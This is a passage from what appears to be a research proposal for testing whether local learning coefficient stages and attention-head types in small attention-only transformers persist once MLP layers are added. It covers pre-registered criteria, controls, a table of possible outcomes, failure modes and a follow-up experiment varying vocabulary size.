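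### Criteria for a match

LLC curves are noisy, and there are many ways to smooth them and many other measures to compare them with. Someone who looks at the curves first will probably find a match somewhere. The criteria should therefore be public before the sampling starts. A reasonable set would be:

- **Plateaus.** All models use the same smoothing and the same tolerance for a flat slope. A boundary counts if it appears in at least four of five seeds and survives both halving and doubling the tolerance.
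- **Timing.** Another measure, such as the bigram score or the prefix-matching score, has to turn within 10 percent of the boundary's step number.
- **Order.** In at least four of five seeds, the bigram score reaches its minimum before the n-gram scores rise most steeply, and that rise comes before prefix matching takes off.
- **Head types.** Previous-token and induction heads have to pass fixed score thresholds, and multigram heads the minimum share of explained positions. Clusters of LLC curves have to agree with these labels better than randomly shuffled labels do.

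The stage boundaries should match events in the same model rather than the step numbers of the original run, because a model with MLP layers may learn faster or slower.

A window of 20 percent would be too wide for the timing criterion because, in the original run, the windows around the boundaries at 6,500 and 8,500 steps would overlap, and a single event could match both. With windows of 10 percent, four boundaries cover about 13 percent of the logarithmic time axis between steps 100 and 50,000, so one match is weak evidence. Three independent matches would happen by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time, although the real measures are not fully independent.

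The test should not require LM3 to appear. Hoogland and colleagues found it in all five of their runs, but the fall in the LLC is small, and Wang and colleagues did not find it in every run of the same design. The test should instead check whether LM3 is rarer with MLP layers, though five seeds allow only a rough comparison. Suppose LM3 appears in all five baseline runs and in two of the five MLP runs. If MLP layers made no difference, seven appearances in ten runs would still be split this way about 8 percent of the time.

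### Why the test needs a case without a circuit

An informal experiment described in a 2026 forum post tested when the LLC tracks circuit formation. It used a small ReLU network that learns to squeeze sparse features into two dimensions. At the standard sparsity of 0.7, only about a quarter of 20 runs showed a clean plateau followed by a jump, in which the effective rank of the weight matrix rose from about 1.81 to 2. When a clean jump occurred, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. The LLC did not mark the emergence of features earlier in training, around step 700.

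The author then lowered the sparsity to 0.3, where there is no jump, and found that the LLC drifted about three times as much as at 0.7. From this, the author concludes that LLC drift does not track circuit formation.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Changing the sparsity changes the data and the loss, so comparing drift across sparsity levels has much the same weakness as comparing raw LLC values between architectures. The network also has no attention layers and learns no language, and the forum post was not peer reviewed. But the result does suggest that an LLC can change a great deal when no circuit is forming, and that a single run may be unrepresentative.

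The one-layer MLP model can serve as a control for induction, because it should learn bigrams and some n-grams but cannot form the usual induction circuit. If its LLC curve has the same dip and rise seen in stages LM3 and LM4, that pattern can't be evidence of the circuit in the two-layer model.

### What each outcome would mean

| Result in the MLP model | Interpretation | Check before accepting it |
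|---|---|---|
| Same plateaus and head types | The findings don't depend on leaving out MLP layers, at least at this size and vocabulary | The one-layer MLP model lacks the plateaus linked to induction |
| Same order of learning, but no plateaus | The order carries over, but the LLC doesn't divide training into the same stages | The baseline and the wide control still show plateaus with the same sampler |
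| Induction heads intact, multigram heads gone | Heads stored phrases largely because the model had no MLP layers to do so | The wide control keeps its multigram heads, and path patching finds the phrases in MLP layers |
| Different order of learning | The account of the stages is specific to attention-only models | The new order holds at other learning rates and doesn't appear in the wide control |

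Intermediate results are quite likely. For example, the number of multigram heads could fall from 11 to six, with some phrases stored in heads and others in neurons. Reporting how much each phrase's prediction depends on heads and how much on neurons would then be more useful than deciding whether the head type "exists".

The second outcome, smooth LLC curves, would be the easiest to misread. The MLP model might really develop more gradually, or its sampler might be too noisy to show plateaus. A useful check is to add each model's sampling noise to the other's LLC curve, then see whether the detection program still finds the known boundaries in the baseline.

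### How the experiment could mislead

| Problem | How it would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler diverges | The running estimate shoots up within a chain | Reduce the step size |
| Chains are too short | The estimate is still climbing at the last step | Use more steps or a larger step size |
| Chains escape to better weights | The estimate turns downward and may become negative | Strengthen the localization |
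| Checkpoints are too coarse | A boundary moves or vanishes when every second checkpoint is left out | Sample more checkpoints around it |
| Vocabulary effect | Most of the n-gram improvement comes from split words | Score whole-word phrases separately |
| Result comes from one seed | The boundary or head type is missing from other runs | Report how many runs have it |
| Forced clusters | The groups change with the algorithm or the number of clusters | Compare with shuffled curves and with ablation labels |
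| Dead neurons | The LLC falls as more neurons stop responding to any input | Use GELU, or count inactive neurons at each checkpoint |

Clustering can be especially misleading because K-means, one of the algorithms that Wang and colleagues used, always returns the requested number of clusters. If set to find two, it would divide even eight noisy copies of the same curve. A stronger test is to fit the clusters on the baseline's heads and then, after rescaling the curves, assign the MLP model's heads to those clusters. The induction heads should fall in the same cluster.

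MLP layers can have dead neurons, a problem the attention-only model could not have. If a ReLU neuron never activates, its 513 parameters can all vary slightly without affecting the output. Each dead neuron lowers the highest possible LLC by 256.5. If many neurons died at about the same time, the LLC might dip much as it does in LM3, with no change in any head. GELU avoids the exact version of this problem, so it is the better choice for the main experiment.

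A second experiment should vary the vocabulary size. Replacing the 5,000-token vocabulary with GPT-2's full 50,257 tokens would add 23.2 million parameters to the MLP model, for a total of 27.6 million, and the attention blocks would hold only about 2 percent of them. A 10,000-token vocabulary would add only 2.6 million. Training models with and without MLP layers on both the 5,000-token and 10,000-token vocabularies would show whether a missing LM1 plateau comes from the MLP layers, the tokenizer or their combination.
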